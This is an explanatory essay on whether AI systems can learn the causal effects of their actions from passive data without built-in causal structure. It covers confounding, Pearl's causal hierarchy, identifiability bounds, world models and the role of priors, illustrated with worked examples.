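# Can AI systems learn the causal consequences of their actions from data without built-in causal structure?

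## Observing, acting and prior assumptions

Causal inference is the study of how to distinguish what an action or event causes from what usually accompanies it. Much of the work concerns drugs, policies and prices, but it also matters for artificial intelligence because an agent that plans, such as a robot or a language model operating a computer, chooses an action by predicting its result. Most learning systems learn to predict by fitting large amounts of recorded data, usually without being told which regularities reflect cause and effect. Researchers disagree about how far such a system can work this out for itself.

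What an AI system can learn about the effects of its actions depends heavily on where its data come from. Observational data record a system running undisturbed, while interventional data record what happened after someone set a variable from outside. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) notes that with observational data, the learner does not control the action whose effect it is trying to learn. Only a tiny fraction of the world's data comes from controlled attempts to answer a particular question, so an agent that could learn only from such data would be badly limited.

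### A drug that helps and looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill. The doctors keep a drug mainly for severe cases, and give it to 20% of the mild patients and 80% of the severe ones. The records look like this.

| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
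| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

A system trained only on data about who took the drug and who recovered would predict a 58% chance of recovery for a treated patient and 72% for an untreated one. Both predictions are correct as long as doctors keep prescribing the same way. An insurer forecasting next month's recoveries from the prescription list could use them without adjustment.

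A hospital deciding whether to buy more of the drug could not rely on the raw records. If it treated everyone, 450 mild and 250 severe patients would recover, or 70% of the total. If it treated no one, 400 mild and 200 severe patients would recover, or 60%. The drug therefore raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points for mild and severe patients alike, even though the recovery rate in the raw records is fourteen points lower for treated patients than for untreated ones.

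The problem is that severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of an action and its apparent result that makes the two correlated even when neither causes the other. Doctors tend to prescribe the drug to severely ill people, who are less likely to recover, so most of the treated group would have done badly anyway.

Confounding can just as easily make a treatment look better than it is. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) constructs a case where doctors give a drug mostly to patients with a symptom that only naturally resistant people develop. The survival rate is 74% among treated patients and 32% among untreated patients. But it would be only 25% if the doctors treated everyone, and 40% if they treated no one.

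### Interventions, graphs and adjustment

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the framework now in use, illustrated the difference between observing and acting with a barometer. A low reading is a sign of a coming storm, but not if someone has forced the needle down. Pearl pointed out in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013, first presented in 1994) that ordinary conditioning on "the barometer reads x" treats the two cases alike. He therefore gave the forced reading its own notation, $do(X = x)$. Whether probability theory needs this addition is disputed, since one can also represent the agent's choice as another variable.

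An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The standard example is an agent's free choice of action. $X$ stands for treatment, $Y$ for recovery and $Z$ for severity, where a value of 1 means treated, recovered and severe, respectively. In the hospital, $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$ is 0.58 and $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ is 0.70.

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The hospital's graph has three arrows: from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. An intervention on treatment deletes the first arrow and keeps the other two. A randomised trial does the same by replacing the doctor's judgement with a coin toss. Deleting only that arrow assumes modularity, which in Pearl's account means that an elementary action overrules one mechanism and leaves the others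 unchanged.

With the graph in hand, one can compute the effect of treating people without treating anyone. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, works through a graph of the same shape, with gender in the place of severity, and arrives at the *adjustment formula*:

$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

For treatment this comes to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. The ordinary conditional probability is the same sum weighted instead by $P(Z=z \mid X=x)$, the mix of mild and severe cases *among the treated*, and comes to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58. If the doctors had prescribed by tossing a coin, the two sets of weights would match, and observing would give the same answer as intervening.

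The formula works only if severity is recorded and the arrows are right. Pearl notes that a graph like this one, with an arrow between every pair of variables, has no testable implications, so the data can neither support nor refute it. Suppose the third column had instead recorded a complication caused by the drug, and nothing confounded treatment and outcome. With the same thousand records, no adjustment would be needed, 58% and 72% would be the true results of treating and not treating, and the drug would be harmful.

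### Three levels of question

A *structural causal model* is a causal graph with an equation and a noise term for every variable, from which one can compute the result of any intervention. For the hospital, these equations will do:

$$Z = [U_Z < 0.5], \quad X = [U_X < 0.2 + 0.6Z], \quad Y = [U_Y < 0.8 + 0.1X - 0.4Z]$$

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Each $U$ is an independent random number between 0 and 1 that stands for everything the model leaves out. To simulate treating everyone, we replace the second equation with $X = 1$ and run the model again.

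Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Association* covers what one observation indicates about another (how likely is the disease, given this symptom?). *Intervention* covers the results of acting (if I take an aspirin, will my headache go?). *Counterfactuals* cover what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different (would my headache have gone without the aspirin?). *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) matches each level to the kind of model it requires. Association requires only a joint probability distribution over the variables, intervention requires a graph whose arrows represent causal relations, and counterfactuals require a full structural causal model.

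The hospital example shows why the last step requires something extra. Suppose a severe patient went untreated and did not recover, and we want to know whether the drug would have saved her. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023) describes the standard three-stage computation. First, we use what happened to narrow down the noise. Since she failed to recover without treatment, her $U_Y$ was at least 0.4. Second, we set $X = 1$. Third, we predict the outcome under treatment, where she recovers if $U_Y$ is below 0.5. Her $U_Y$ must therefore fall between 0.4 and 0.5, which is 0.1 of the possible 0.6, so the drug would have saved her with probability one in six.

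Suppose the model instead gives each patient two unrelated noise terms, one that matters if she takes the drug and one that matters if she doesn't. The recovery rates in the table and the results of every possible trial stay the same, but her chance of having been saved is now one in two. No experiment can decide between these models, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. A similar gap separates the first two levels, and Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at the next.

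A planning agent mostly needs the second level, intervention. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as looking forward from the present and counterfactual questions as looking back at events that have already occurred. An agent needs counterfactuals when it has to work out which of its past actions caused a failure.

### Why every learner starts with a bias

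The arrows in the hospital example came from knowing that patients are ill before they are treated and that doctors examine them before treating them, not from the records. When designers write assumptions of this kind into a system, as a graph, as equations or as a probability distribution over these, the system has *explicit prior structure*. *Inductive bias* is much broader and covers any tendency of a learner to prefer some explanations of the data over others, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A neural network with no causal graph still has inductive biases from its architecture and training procedure.

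No system can learn causes without prior assumptions. The reason lies in the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which date from the 1990s and are due mainly to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner knows whether each of six kinds is tasty and has to guess about the other two. Those two could turn out in four ways, all of which fit the data equally well. Whatever rule the learner follows, it gets both guesses right in one of the four cases, one right in two of them, and neither right in the last. Averaged over the four cases, every rule does exactly as well as tossing a coin.

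Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the averaging. They argue that giving every possibility equal weight amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible, so the theorems are no reason to think all algorithms equally good. They accept that any procedure that maps data alone to conclusions must have a bias. But many standard algorithms take a second input besides the data, a model or set of hypotheses that the user chooses and that makes the bias explicit.

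A learner can pick up biases from earlier experience, but not its first one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that the same counting argument applies to learning which biases work. In the paper's example, each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed rule for responding to inputs, and every possible rule is equally common. Each day the creatures face a new input, and those that respond wrongly die. After three days the survivors have a perfect record, but on day four they do no better than chance. Evolution can improve on chance only if some rules are more common than others in the initial population.

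The bias does not have to be about causes, or about any particular subject. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) rejects the common inference from no free lunch to a need for domain-specific knowledge, and argues for a single universal preference for data with a short description. Since some bias will be present in any case, "without built-in causal structure" has to mean without explicit prior structure. Whether a system learns the right causal explanations then depends on whether its bias happens to favour them.

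### World models

People apply the term "world model" to video generators, robot simulators and much else, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what one is or what it should predict. For planning, it is useful to define a *world model* narrowly, as a predictor of the next state or observation given the current one and an action. In the notation of *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), the model approximates $P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the distribution of the next observation given the current state and action, so the agent can predict an action's result without carrying it out.

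*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a world model explicit when it is a separate component. Its examples include MuZero and the Dreamer family, which plan or train inside a learned model of how their environment responds. A world model can also be implicit, when an agent behaves as if it could predict results but has no separate component that makes the predictions.

A prediction is not causal just because the model takes an action as an input. The Shanghai team require a useful world model to predict how the environment changes under intervention, as well as how observations vary together. The hospital example shows how a model could fail that requirement. A predictor trained on the records with severity included in the state will learn the four rates in the body of the table, which are the right ones for deciding whom to treat. Without severity, the same predictor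 with the same training will learn 58% and 72%. Pearl's 1994 paper gives the general rule that, in a model whose noise terms are independent, once you know the values of all the direct causes of $X$, it makes no further difference whether $X$ took its value naturally or by intervention.

In practice, the state is rarely complete. *Agentic World Modeling* notes that a language model predicting the results of an agent's actions has only the description of the environment that fits in its prompt, which may omit evidence relevant to what happens next. Such an omission always makes predictions less precise, but it causes the kind of error in the hospital example only if the missing information also influenced which actions people took in the training data.

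### New situations, new actions, changed mechanisms

Any learned predictor can fail on cases that are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike its training data. For causal prediction, it helps to separate three ways this can happen, because each requires different knowledge.

The system may also have to make predictions in a new situation. Suppose a second hospital takes mostly emergencies, and 90% of its patients are severe. The four recovery rates still hold, and only their weights change. Treating everyone now gives 54% recovery, and treating no one gives 44%. A system that had learned only the bottom row of the table could not make that correction. If the second hospital treats children and the first saw none, even the four rates may not apply, and the prediction depends on how the learner's bias leads it to generalize from adults to children.

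The action may not appear in the data. If no doctor ever gave a double dose, the hospital's records contain no examples of its effect, however many patients they cover. Predicting the result requires some knowledge of how the drug works, or a guess based on the doses that doctors did give.

Or the mechanism itself may have changed. If the infection becomes resistant to the drug, the equation for $Y$ is different, and even a structural causal model that fully described last year's hospital will give wrong answers until it is updated. The literature on causal generative models makes a related distinction between ways of altering a mechanism. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) calls them perfect and imperfect interventions. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its old causes, as the order to treat everyone does, while an imperfect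 one changes how the variable depends on them. Resistance is imperfect in this sense, because recovery still depends on severity and treatment, but by a different rule.

Pearl's 2019 article lists changed environments, unrepresentative samples and untried actions among the problems that causal models can handle. This claim is about what one can compute with a causal model one already has, and it leaves open whether a system can learn that model.

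### Learning passively, acting later

An active learner produces data by its own actions, while a passive learner only receives data. This distinction is different from the one between observational and interventional data, because the data a passive learner receives can include the results of other people's interventions. For example, someone who reads the report of a drug trial is learning passively from interventional data.

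In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent could learn to experiment from records of past experiments. The agent trains only by imitating the recorded actions of an expert, who intervenes on each variable in a small artificial system to see what it affects, then uses the findings to reach a goal. The agent is given no causal graph. At test time it runs its own interventions, on systems containing a causal link that was absent from every system in its training. It therefore learns passively but is tested actively. A network fitted to the hospital's records and tested on next month's patients also learns passively and without a graph, but it never acts, and it is tested under the same conditions it trained on. It could predict those patients' outcomes accurately and still have the effect of the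 drug backwards.

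## Why passive observation does not settle what an action will do

More records of the same kind would not help a network that had learned the drug's effect backwards, as an example with two variables shows. Suppose that over a long run $X$ is 1 half the time and $Y$ matches $X$ 90% of the time, so that each of the two matching combinations makes up 45% of the records and each of the two mismatches makes up 5%. At least three mechanisms would produce exactly these frequencies.

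| Mechanism | How the values arise | Chance that Y = 1 after setting X to 1 | Chance that X = 1 after setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | A coin toss decides X, and Y copies X with a 10% error rate | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | A coin toss decides Y, and X copies Y with a 10% error rate | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden factor drives both | A hidden coin toss decides X, and Y copies the hidden toss with a 10% error rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |

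Any dataset, whatever its size, is equally probable under each of these mechanisms. A learner can therefore become certain of the 90% match and still have no evidence about which mechanism in the table produced the data.

If $X$ is an action and $Y$ is recorded later, $Y$ cannot have caused $X$. The hidden factor remains possible, and real systems can combine a hidden factor with a direct effect. Even then, the data limit how likely $Y = 1$ is when $X$ is set to 1. In half the cases $X$ would have been 1 anyway, so setting it to 1 changes nothing, and these cases contribute 0.45 to the probability. In the other half, $Y$ has not been observed with $X$ at 1, so these cases could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. The probability therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.95, and passive data cannot narrow this range further.

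People rarely notice the problem in everyday cases because they already know what causes what. Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, give the example of someone who is sick on half of all days, and who sees a doctor the next day with probability 0.8 if sick and 0.2 if well. A model in which sickness causes doctor's visits fits the records, and so does one in which visits cause sickness. If someone pays this person $100 to see the doctor, the chance that the person is sick stays at 0.5 under the first model but rises to 0.8 under the second, as if the payment had made the person ill. The data alone cannot rule out the second prediction. The effect is not *identifiable*, because two models agree on everything observable but give different answers.

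An action can also have an effect when the data show no correlation. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case in which treatment and recovery are independent and each occurs half the time. The data would be the same whether the treatment did nothing or could cure a quarter of all patients but was never given to them. In the second case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

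### Which graphs fit the same data

*Observationally equivalent models* predict the same passive data but may predict different results for interventions. With three or more variables, only some causal graphs are observationally equivalent to each other.

Suppose $A$ is a fair coin toss, $B$ matches $A$ 90% of the time, and $C$ matches $B$ 90% of the time, with independent errors. $A$ and $C$ then match 82% of the time, and once $B$ is known, $A$ gives no further information about $C$. The chain $A \to B \to C$, the reversed chain $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$, and the fork $A \leftarrow B \to C$, in which $B$ causes both $A$ and $C$, can all produce this pattern. Setting $B$ to 1 would distinguish them. In the first chain, $C$ would be 1 with probability 0.9, while the probability that $A$ is 1 would stay at 0.5. In the reversed chain, only the probability for $A$ would change, and in the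 fork, both would.

A *collider* is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, as in $A \to B \leftarrow C$, and it produces a detectable pattern in passive data. Suppose a car starts exactly when its battery is charged and its tank has fuel, and that charge and fuel are unrelated across all cars. Among the cars that fail to start, they are related, since a charged battery means the tank must be empty. A chain or fork with "car starts" as the middle variable cannot produce this pattern, because its outer variables become independent once the middle one is known.

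If there are no hidden common causes, two graphs fit the same passive data when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. Passive data can therefore reveal the direction of some arrows but not others. Causal discovery algorithms rely on this, but they need further assumptions, including one about hidden variables.

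### The causal hierarchy theorem

The *causal hierarchy theorem*, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved, shows that these examples are typical. It covers all acyclic structural causal models over a fixed, finite set of observed variables, including models with hidden common causes. One level of Pearl's hierarchy *collapses* to a lower level, relative to a model $M^*$, if every model that agrees with $M^*$ on all lower-level statements also agrees with it on all higher-level statements. If intervention collapsed to association for some system, anyone with unlimited passive data on that system could work out the result of every intervention.

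By the theorem, almost all models have no collapse, meaning that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure is ordinary volume, applied here to a space in which each point stands for all the models that give the same answers to every counterfactual question. Bareinboim and colleagues explain less formally that if someone drew a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing one with a collapse would be zero.

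The word "almost" is needed only for counterfactuals. For example, if $X$ is a coin toss and $Y$ always equals $X$, observations and experiments together determine every counterfactual. But passive observation alone is never enough to determine the effects of every intervention, whatever the model. If some variable in the model affects another, one can build a rival model in which a single hidden factor sets all the observed variables at once. The rival reproduces the passive data exactly, but intervening on one of its variables never changes the others. If no variable in the model affects another, one can add an effect that leaves no trace in the data, as with the treatment that never reaches the patients it would cure.

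A collapse requires the lower level to determine the answer to *every* higher-level question, so its absence means only that at least one question stays open. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, since much of the work in their field identifies conditions under which passive data and modest assumptions are enough to determine the effect of an action.

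Measure zero is also only one way to define a negligible set, and critics of such results object that it depends on the choice of measure. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version that uses topology instead. In their version, the cases in which experimental results fix all counterfactuals form a *meager* set, meaning a countable union of sets, each so sparse that every region of the space contains a smaller region with none of its points. Ibeling and Icard also confirm that observational data never fix the results of all interventions.

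In their topology, the open sets are exactly the hypotheses that one could verify with data, in the lenient sense that some series of tests keeps the rate of false acceptance below a fixed bound and eventually accepts the hypothesis if it is true. A meager set contains no nonempty open set, so no assumption strong enough to license arbitrary counterfactual inferences can be verified, even by someone who could run every possible experiment. A planning agent is better off because it can test some of the assumptions it needs by acting. Passive data look the same whether $X$ causes $Y$ or the two share a hidden cause, but the agent could test this by setting $X$ and observing $Y$.

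### Measuring the gap in bits

The hierarchy theorem shows that information is missing, but not how much. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures the amount as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the results of all single-variable interventions when given the full observational distribution. A counting argument gives a lower bound. If $N$ different sets of intervention results are compatible with the same distribution, at least one set needs about $\log_2 N$ bits, because there are too few shorter programs to produce them all. If all $N$ are equally likely beforehand, the missing information in Shannon's sense is exactly $\log_2 N$ bits, which is about 1.6 bits for the three mechanisms at the start of this section.

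Emadi then constructs systems where $N$ is very large. In the simplest, $n$ variables form a *rooted tree*. A fair coin toss sets one variable, the root, and every other variable copies its parent. Every such tree produces the same passive data, in which all the variables are 0 half the time and all are 1 the other half. There are $n^{n-1}$ such trees, or 9 for three variables and a billion for ten.

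Interventions distinguish the trees because setting a variable to 0 forces all its descendants to 0, while the other variables still follow the coin. The table shows which variables each intervention forces to 0 in each of the nine possible trees for variables $A$, $B$ and $C$.

| Tree | Set A to 0 | Set B to 0 | Set C to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B and A → C | B, C | none | none |
| A → B → C | B, C | C | none |
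| A → C → B | B, C | none | B |
| B → A and B → C | none | A, C | none |
| B → A → C | C | A, C | none |
| B → C → A | none | A, C | A |
| C → A and C → B | none | none | A, B |
| C → A → B | B | none | A, B |
| C → B → A | none | A | A, B |

No two rows are the same, so the three interventions always identify the tree. The same method works for any $n$, because the root is the variable that forces all the others, and the parent of any other variable is the one with the fewest descendants among those that force it. One sentence can describe the passive data completely, but identifying the tree takes another $(n-1)\log_2 n$ bits, or about 30 bits for ten variables.

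The gap can grow faster than this. Emadi's second family has a root and two layers of $m$ variables each, so $n = 2m + 1$. Every variable in the upper layer copies the root. Each variable in the lower layer is 1 only if the root and all the upper-layer variables with arrows into it are 1. Whichever of the $m^2$ possible arrows between the layers are present, the passive data are again all zeros half the time and all ones the other half. The missing information is therefore $m^2$ bits, which grows with the square of the number of variables. The gap cannot grow faster than quadratically for models that draw their mechanisms and noise from a fixed finite list. It stays quadratic even if the predicted distributions may differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of less than 1/4.

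This limits what any learner can infer from observation alone. Suppose we pick the arrows between the layers at random. However many observations the learner has and whatever algorithm it uses, it gets all the intervention results right with probability at most $2^{-m^2}$, the same as by guessing. If we instead ask it one randomly chosen question, about how likely a particular lower variable is to be 0 when we set a particular upper variable to 0, the true answer is either 1/2 or 1. The learner's average error on such a question is at least 1/4, which it could achieve without any data by always answering 3/4.

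When $m = 10$, there are 21 variables and 100 possible arrows. An agent that holds one upper-layer variable at 0 learns nothing on trials where the root is 0. But on the first trial where the root is 1, the lower-layer variables that are 0 are exactly the ones that the held variable affects. Such a trial comes after two tries on average, so the agent can work out which of the 100 possible arrows exist in about twenty trials, whereas even a billion passive observations would not settle any of them.

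### What narrows the gap

In both of Emadi's families, the only missing information is the graph. More generally, a known graph and observational data are enough to predict the effects of an intervention if the variables have independent noise terms and every combination of values has some chance of occurring. One can then multiply the observed conditional probabilities of each variable given its parents, leaving out the variables that the intervention sets, as the adjustment formula did for the hospital. Every combination must be possible because, if the doctors had treated every severe patient, no calculation on the records could have supplied the 40% recovery rate for untreated severe cases.

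Even when the causal graph is known, hidden common causes can prevent passive data from settling what an action will do. Emadi builds pairs of variables in which $X$ affects $Y$ and the two also share a hidden cause. Setting $X$ to 1 gives $Y = 1$ with probability either 1/2 or 3/4, as in the example of the treatment that missed the patients it would cure, and in both cases the passive data look like two unrelated coin tosses. Neither the graph nor the data show which probability is correct, so each pair adds one bit of missing information.

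Without a known graph, researchers often assume *faithfulness*, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the graph's structure rather than from effects that happen to cancel. If noise is also independent and every combination of values is possible, the gap shrinks to at most about $\log_2(n!)$ bits, the information needed to put $n$ variables in order. For ten variables this is 22 bits. For two it is one bit, the choice between "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" once hidden factors are excluded. Emadi also shows that typical distributions with no independences among the variables reach this limit. For these distributions, all $n!$ orderings fit the data and imply different results for interventions. The assumptions help most when the true graph is sparse, because missing arrows create the independences that give information about direction.

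### Where equivalent models agree

Emadi's families are worst cases, built so that the passive data contain no information about the hidden arrows. Variables in real systems seldom copy each other perfectly. The two-variable example shows that noise alone does not remove the problem, but passive data from an ordinary system could be missing far less information than in these constructions.

An agent may also not need the missing information. Suppose the records on cars include the brightness of the dashboard lights, which correlates with battery charge. If there are no hidden common causes, passive data do not show which of the two causes the other, so they do not settle whether charging the battery would brighten the lights. But the collider fixes the direction of the arrow from the battery to the car starting. Both remaining graphs therefore imply that charging the battery would help the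 car start by the same amount, and someone who only wants to start the car does not need to know which graph is correct.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure. The procedure starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the observations. It finds an intervention on which some of them disagree, carries it out on the real system, discards the models that predicted wrongly, and repeats. Each intervention has a score that reflects how far it departs from what was observed, and the procedure stops when no intervention with a score below a chosen limit separates the remaining models. If the true model was in the original set, every remaining model is then correct about every permitted intervention within that limit, including those that nobody carried out. Many models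 may remain, but predicting the effects of these interventions does not require knowing which one is true.

The researchers tested the procedure by using it to study image classifiers. Each image showed three handwritten digits whose ink hue varied with digit size, so a network could get the right answer from either shape or hue. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate as for labels based only on hue. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was responding to, and the certificates held whenever the correct description of the network was among the candidates.

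That last condition is a serious weakness. Some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate description relied on, so certificates covering interventions on that unit could be wrong without warning. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the faulty certificates. A learner in an unfamiliar environment has even less assurance that its candidates include the correct description.

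### What the theorem leaves open

Observational data alone can leave the effect of an intervention undetermined, but even a little experimental data can settle it. In the two-variable example, an agent could set $X$ to 1 twenty times and conclude that $X$ causes $Y$ if $Y$ was 1 at least fifteen times. It would wrongly reach that conclusion about 2% of the time if a hidden factor were responsible, and would miss a real effect about 1% of the time. The agent could also learn this from a report of someone else's trials.

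Written descriptions can also supply the missing information. Emadi notes that the bound on observational learners does not directly apply to tests that provide a causal graph or a story about how the variables are connected, because these give the learner more than samples of the variables. Much of the text that language models train on contains such descriptions.

A learner may also start with a good prior. Equivalent models predict the same passive data whatever the prior, but a prior can rank them, and the ranking may be right. The hierarchy theorem covers every possible model over a set of variables, but the systems an agent meets may match only a small and unusual selection of them. A learner whose prior suited that selection could predict the results of actions well, even though its data gave it no reason to choose one equivalent model over another.

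## What a prior must supply, and whether a general-purpose prior is enough

If passive data cannot distinguish between observationally equivalent models, any preference among them must come from the learner's *prior*, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees the data. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright summed up the general point as "no causes in, no causes out", meaning that an argument for a causal conclusion needs at least one causal premise. Pearl agrees, and he added the do-operator because he holds that ordinary probability theory cannot express such premises.

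Many statisticians reject Pearl's second claim. In a 2019 review of one of Pearl's books, the statistician Andrew Gelman called it baffling that Pearl and his colleagues wrap statistical problems in a causal structure. Pearl replied in a comment below the review that "we need to enrich our language with a do-operator". If Pearl is right, a system built only to model probabilities lacks something a learner must start with.

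### Causal inference without the do-operator

Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, argue that probability theory is enough, provided one writes down a joint distribution over every setting of interest, including the world after the intervention. Their main example is a survey of people with headaches. $Z$ is how severe the headache was at first, $T$ is the dose of aspirin the person chose, and $Y$ is how long the headache lasted:

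$$T = Z^a \varepsilon_T, \qquad Y = \frac{Z^b}{T^c}\,\varepsilon_Y$$

The two $\varepsilon$ terms are random noise, and $c$ measures how well aspirin works. The paper plots the case $c = 1$, where doubling the dose halves the length of any given headache. But people with bad headaches take more aspirin, so with the paper's values for the other parameters, people who took twice the dose had headaches about 55% longer on average.

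To find the effect of assigning a dose, Mlodozeniec and colleagues add a second set of variables, $Z^*$, $T^*$ and $Y^*$, for a person whose dose someone else fixes at $t^*$. They then make three assumptions about how the second set relates to the first:

- Initial severity has the same distribution in both.
- The assigned dose does not depend on severity.
- Duration depends on severity and dose in the same way in both, or $q(y \mid t, z) = p(y \mid t, z)$, where $p$ describes the survey and $q$ the world after the intervention.

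The remaining steps use only ordinary probability, without the do-operator. The expected duration is proportional to $(t^*)^{-c}$, so doubling the assigned dose halves it.

The third assumption supplies most of the model's causal content. We could instead leave severity out and assume that the relation between dose and duration carries over, so that $q(y \mid t) = p(y \mid t)$. This also gives a valid joint distribution and fits the survey equally well, but it predicts that doubling everyone's dose would make headaches 55% longer. Neither the survey nor probability theory gives us a reason to choose one model over the other. We prefer the first because we believe that the body responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it, which is the modularity assumption from Pearl's framework. The joint model therefore contains a causal premise, written as an equation between two distributions instead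 of as an arrow.

Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, make the same argument with a general method. They draw the causal graph for the recorded data and give each variable a parameter that governs how it depends on its causes. They then redraw the graph without the arrows into the treatment, and the two graphs share every parameter except the treatment's. The method needs a causal graph as input, and as in the hospital example, the same records can lead to opposite treatment choices depending on the graph.

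The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Gelman accepts that solving causal problems requires substantive assumptions as well as data analysis. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider the dispute mainly semantic, because Pearl uses "statistical" only for properties of the distribution that produced the observations, while many statisticians also study how distributions change.

Each notation still has practical advantages. A joint model requires the modeller to state what the intervention leaves unchanged. It also extends easily to imperfect interventions, such as an official recommendation to take more aspirin, after which people with worse headaches would still take more. Lattimore and Rohde concede that Pearl's approach uses simpler graphs, and that researchers using it discovered some of the main results on hidden confounders.

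Neither notation protects against a wrong assumption. Suppose the survey also recorded prostaglandin levels after the dose, and aspirin works mainly by changing them. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that a modeller who treated these levels like initial severity, as independent of the assigned dose, would remove most of the drug's effect from the model.

A learning system therefore needs some assumption about what stays the same when someone acts, but it does not need a do-operator or a graph. A neural network could encode this assumption implicitly in its weights.

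### What data do to a prior

The two-variable example from the previous section shows which data can change such a commitment. $X$ and $Y$ match in 90% of the records whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$. Suppose a learner considers only these two hypotheses and gives the first a probability of 0.7. Every passive record is equally probable under both, so Bayes' rule leaves the 0.7 unchanged, even after a billion records. If we ask the learner how likely $Y = 1$ is after someone sets $X$ to 1, it averages the two predictions:

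$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$$

The forecast is coherent, but its 0.7 comes entirely from the prior. The learner would make the same forecast even if $X$ had no effect on $Y$.

Experiments are different because the hypotheses make conflicting predictions about them. Each time the learner sets $X$ to 1 and sees $Y = 1$, the odds in favour of "X causes Y" are multiplied by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Each time it sees $Y = 0$, they fall to a fifth of their previous value. Ten experiments, nine of which give $Y = 1$, multiply the odds by about 40. This raises the probability that X causes Y from 0.7 to about 0.99 and the forecast from 0.78 to 0.90.

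Ortega (2011), in *Bayesian Causal Induction*, does the same kind of calculation with a weaker link between the variables. He starts with even odds on the two causal directions, and a passive observation leaves them even. A single successful intervention then raises the probability of "X causes Y" to 3/5. The method treats causal direction as another random variable, so ordinary Bayesian updating applies to it once the model describes what an intervention does.

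Experiments can also correct a bad prior, unless it gives the true hypothesis a probability of exactly zero. A learner that started by giving "X causes Y" a probability of 0.01 would raise it to 0.29 after nine successes in ten experiments, and to 0.94 after eighteen successes in twenty.

Without experiments, an effect may not be identifiable. Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Causal inference with Bayes rule*, note that the Bayesian answer then stays sensitive to the prior however much data there is, although the data may still give useful bounds. If the two-variable example allows for a hidden factor, for instance, the prior determines where the forecast falls between the bounds of 0.45 and 0.95.

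### Priors that favour a direction

Passive data left the 0.7 unchanged because both hypotheses made the records equally probable. The hypotheses need not do so, because "$X$ causes $Y$" gives the records a definite probability only once the learner also has a prior over how often $X$ occurs and how $Y$ responds to it.

One natural choice treats the cause and the mechanism as independent, so that knowing how common $X$ is reveals nothing about how $Y$ responds to it. Suppose the learner considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, and does the same for the opposite direction with $X$ and $Y$ swapped. Let $x_1$ and $x_0$ be the number of records in which $X$ is 1 and 0, and define $y_1$ and $y_0$ likewise. The formula for the relative support is then short:

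$$\frac{P(\text{records} \mid X \to Y)}{P(\text{records} \mid Y \to X)} = \frac{(y_1+1)(y_0+1)}{(x_1+1)(x_0+1)}$$

If both variables are 1 in exactly half the records, the ratio is 1 and the data still favour neither direction. But suppose that, of 1,000 records, 500 have $X = 1$ and 100 have $Y = 1$. The ratio is then 0.36, and the probability that $X$ causes $Y$ falls from 0.7 to 0.46 without any experiment.

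More data would not strengthen this evidence, because the ratio is still 0.36 with a million records in the same proportions. The ratio also depends on the exact prior. If the prior instead makes a cause's rate $r$ somewhat more likely to be near one half, with probability density proportional to $r(1-r)$, the ratio is exactly 1 for every possible dataset. Cause and mechanism are independent under both priors, so independence alone does not guarantee that the data will favour a direction.

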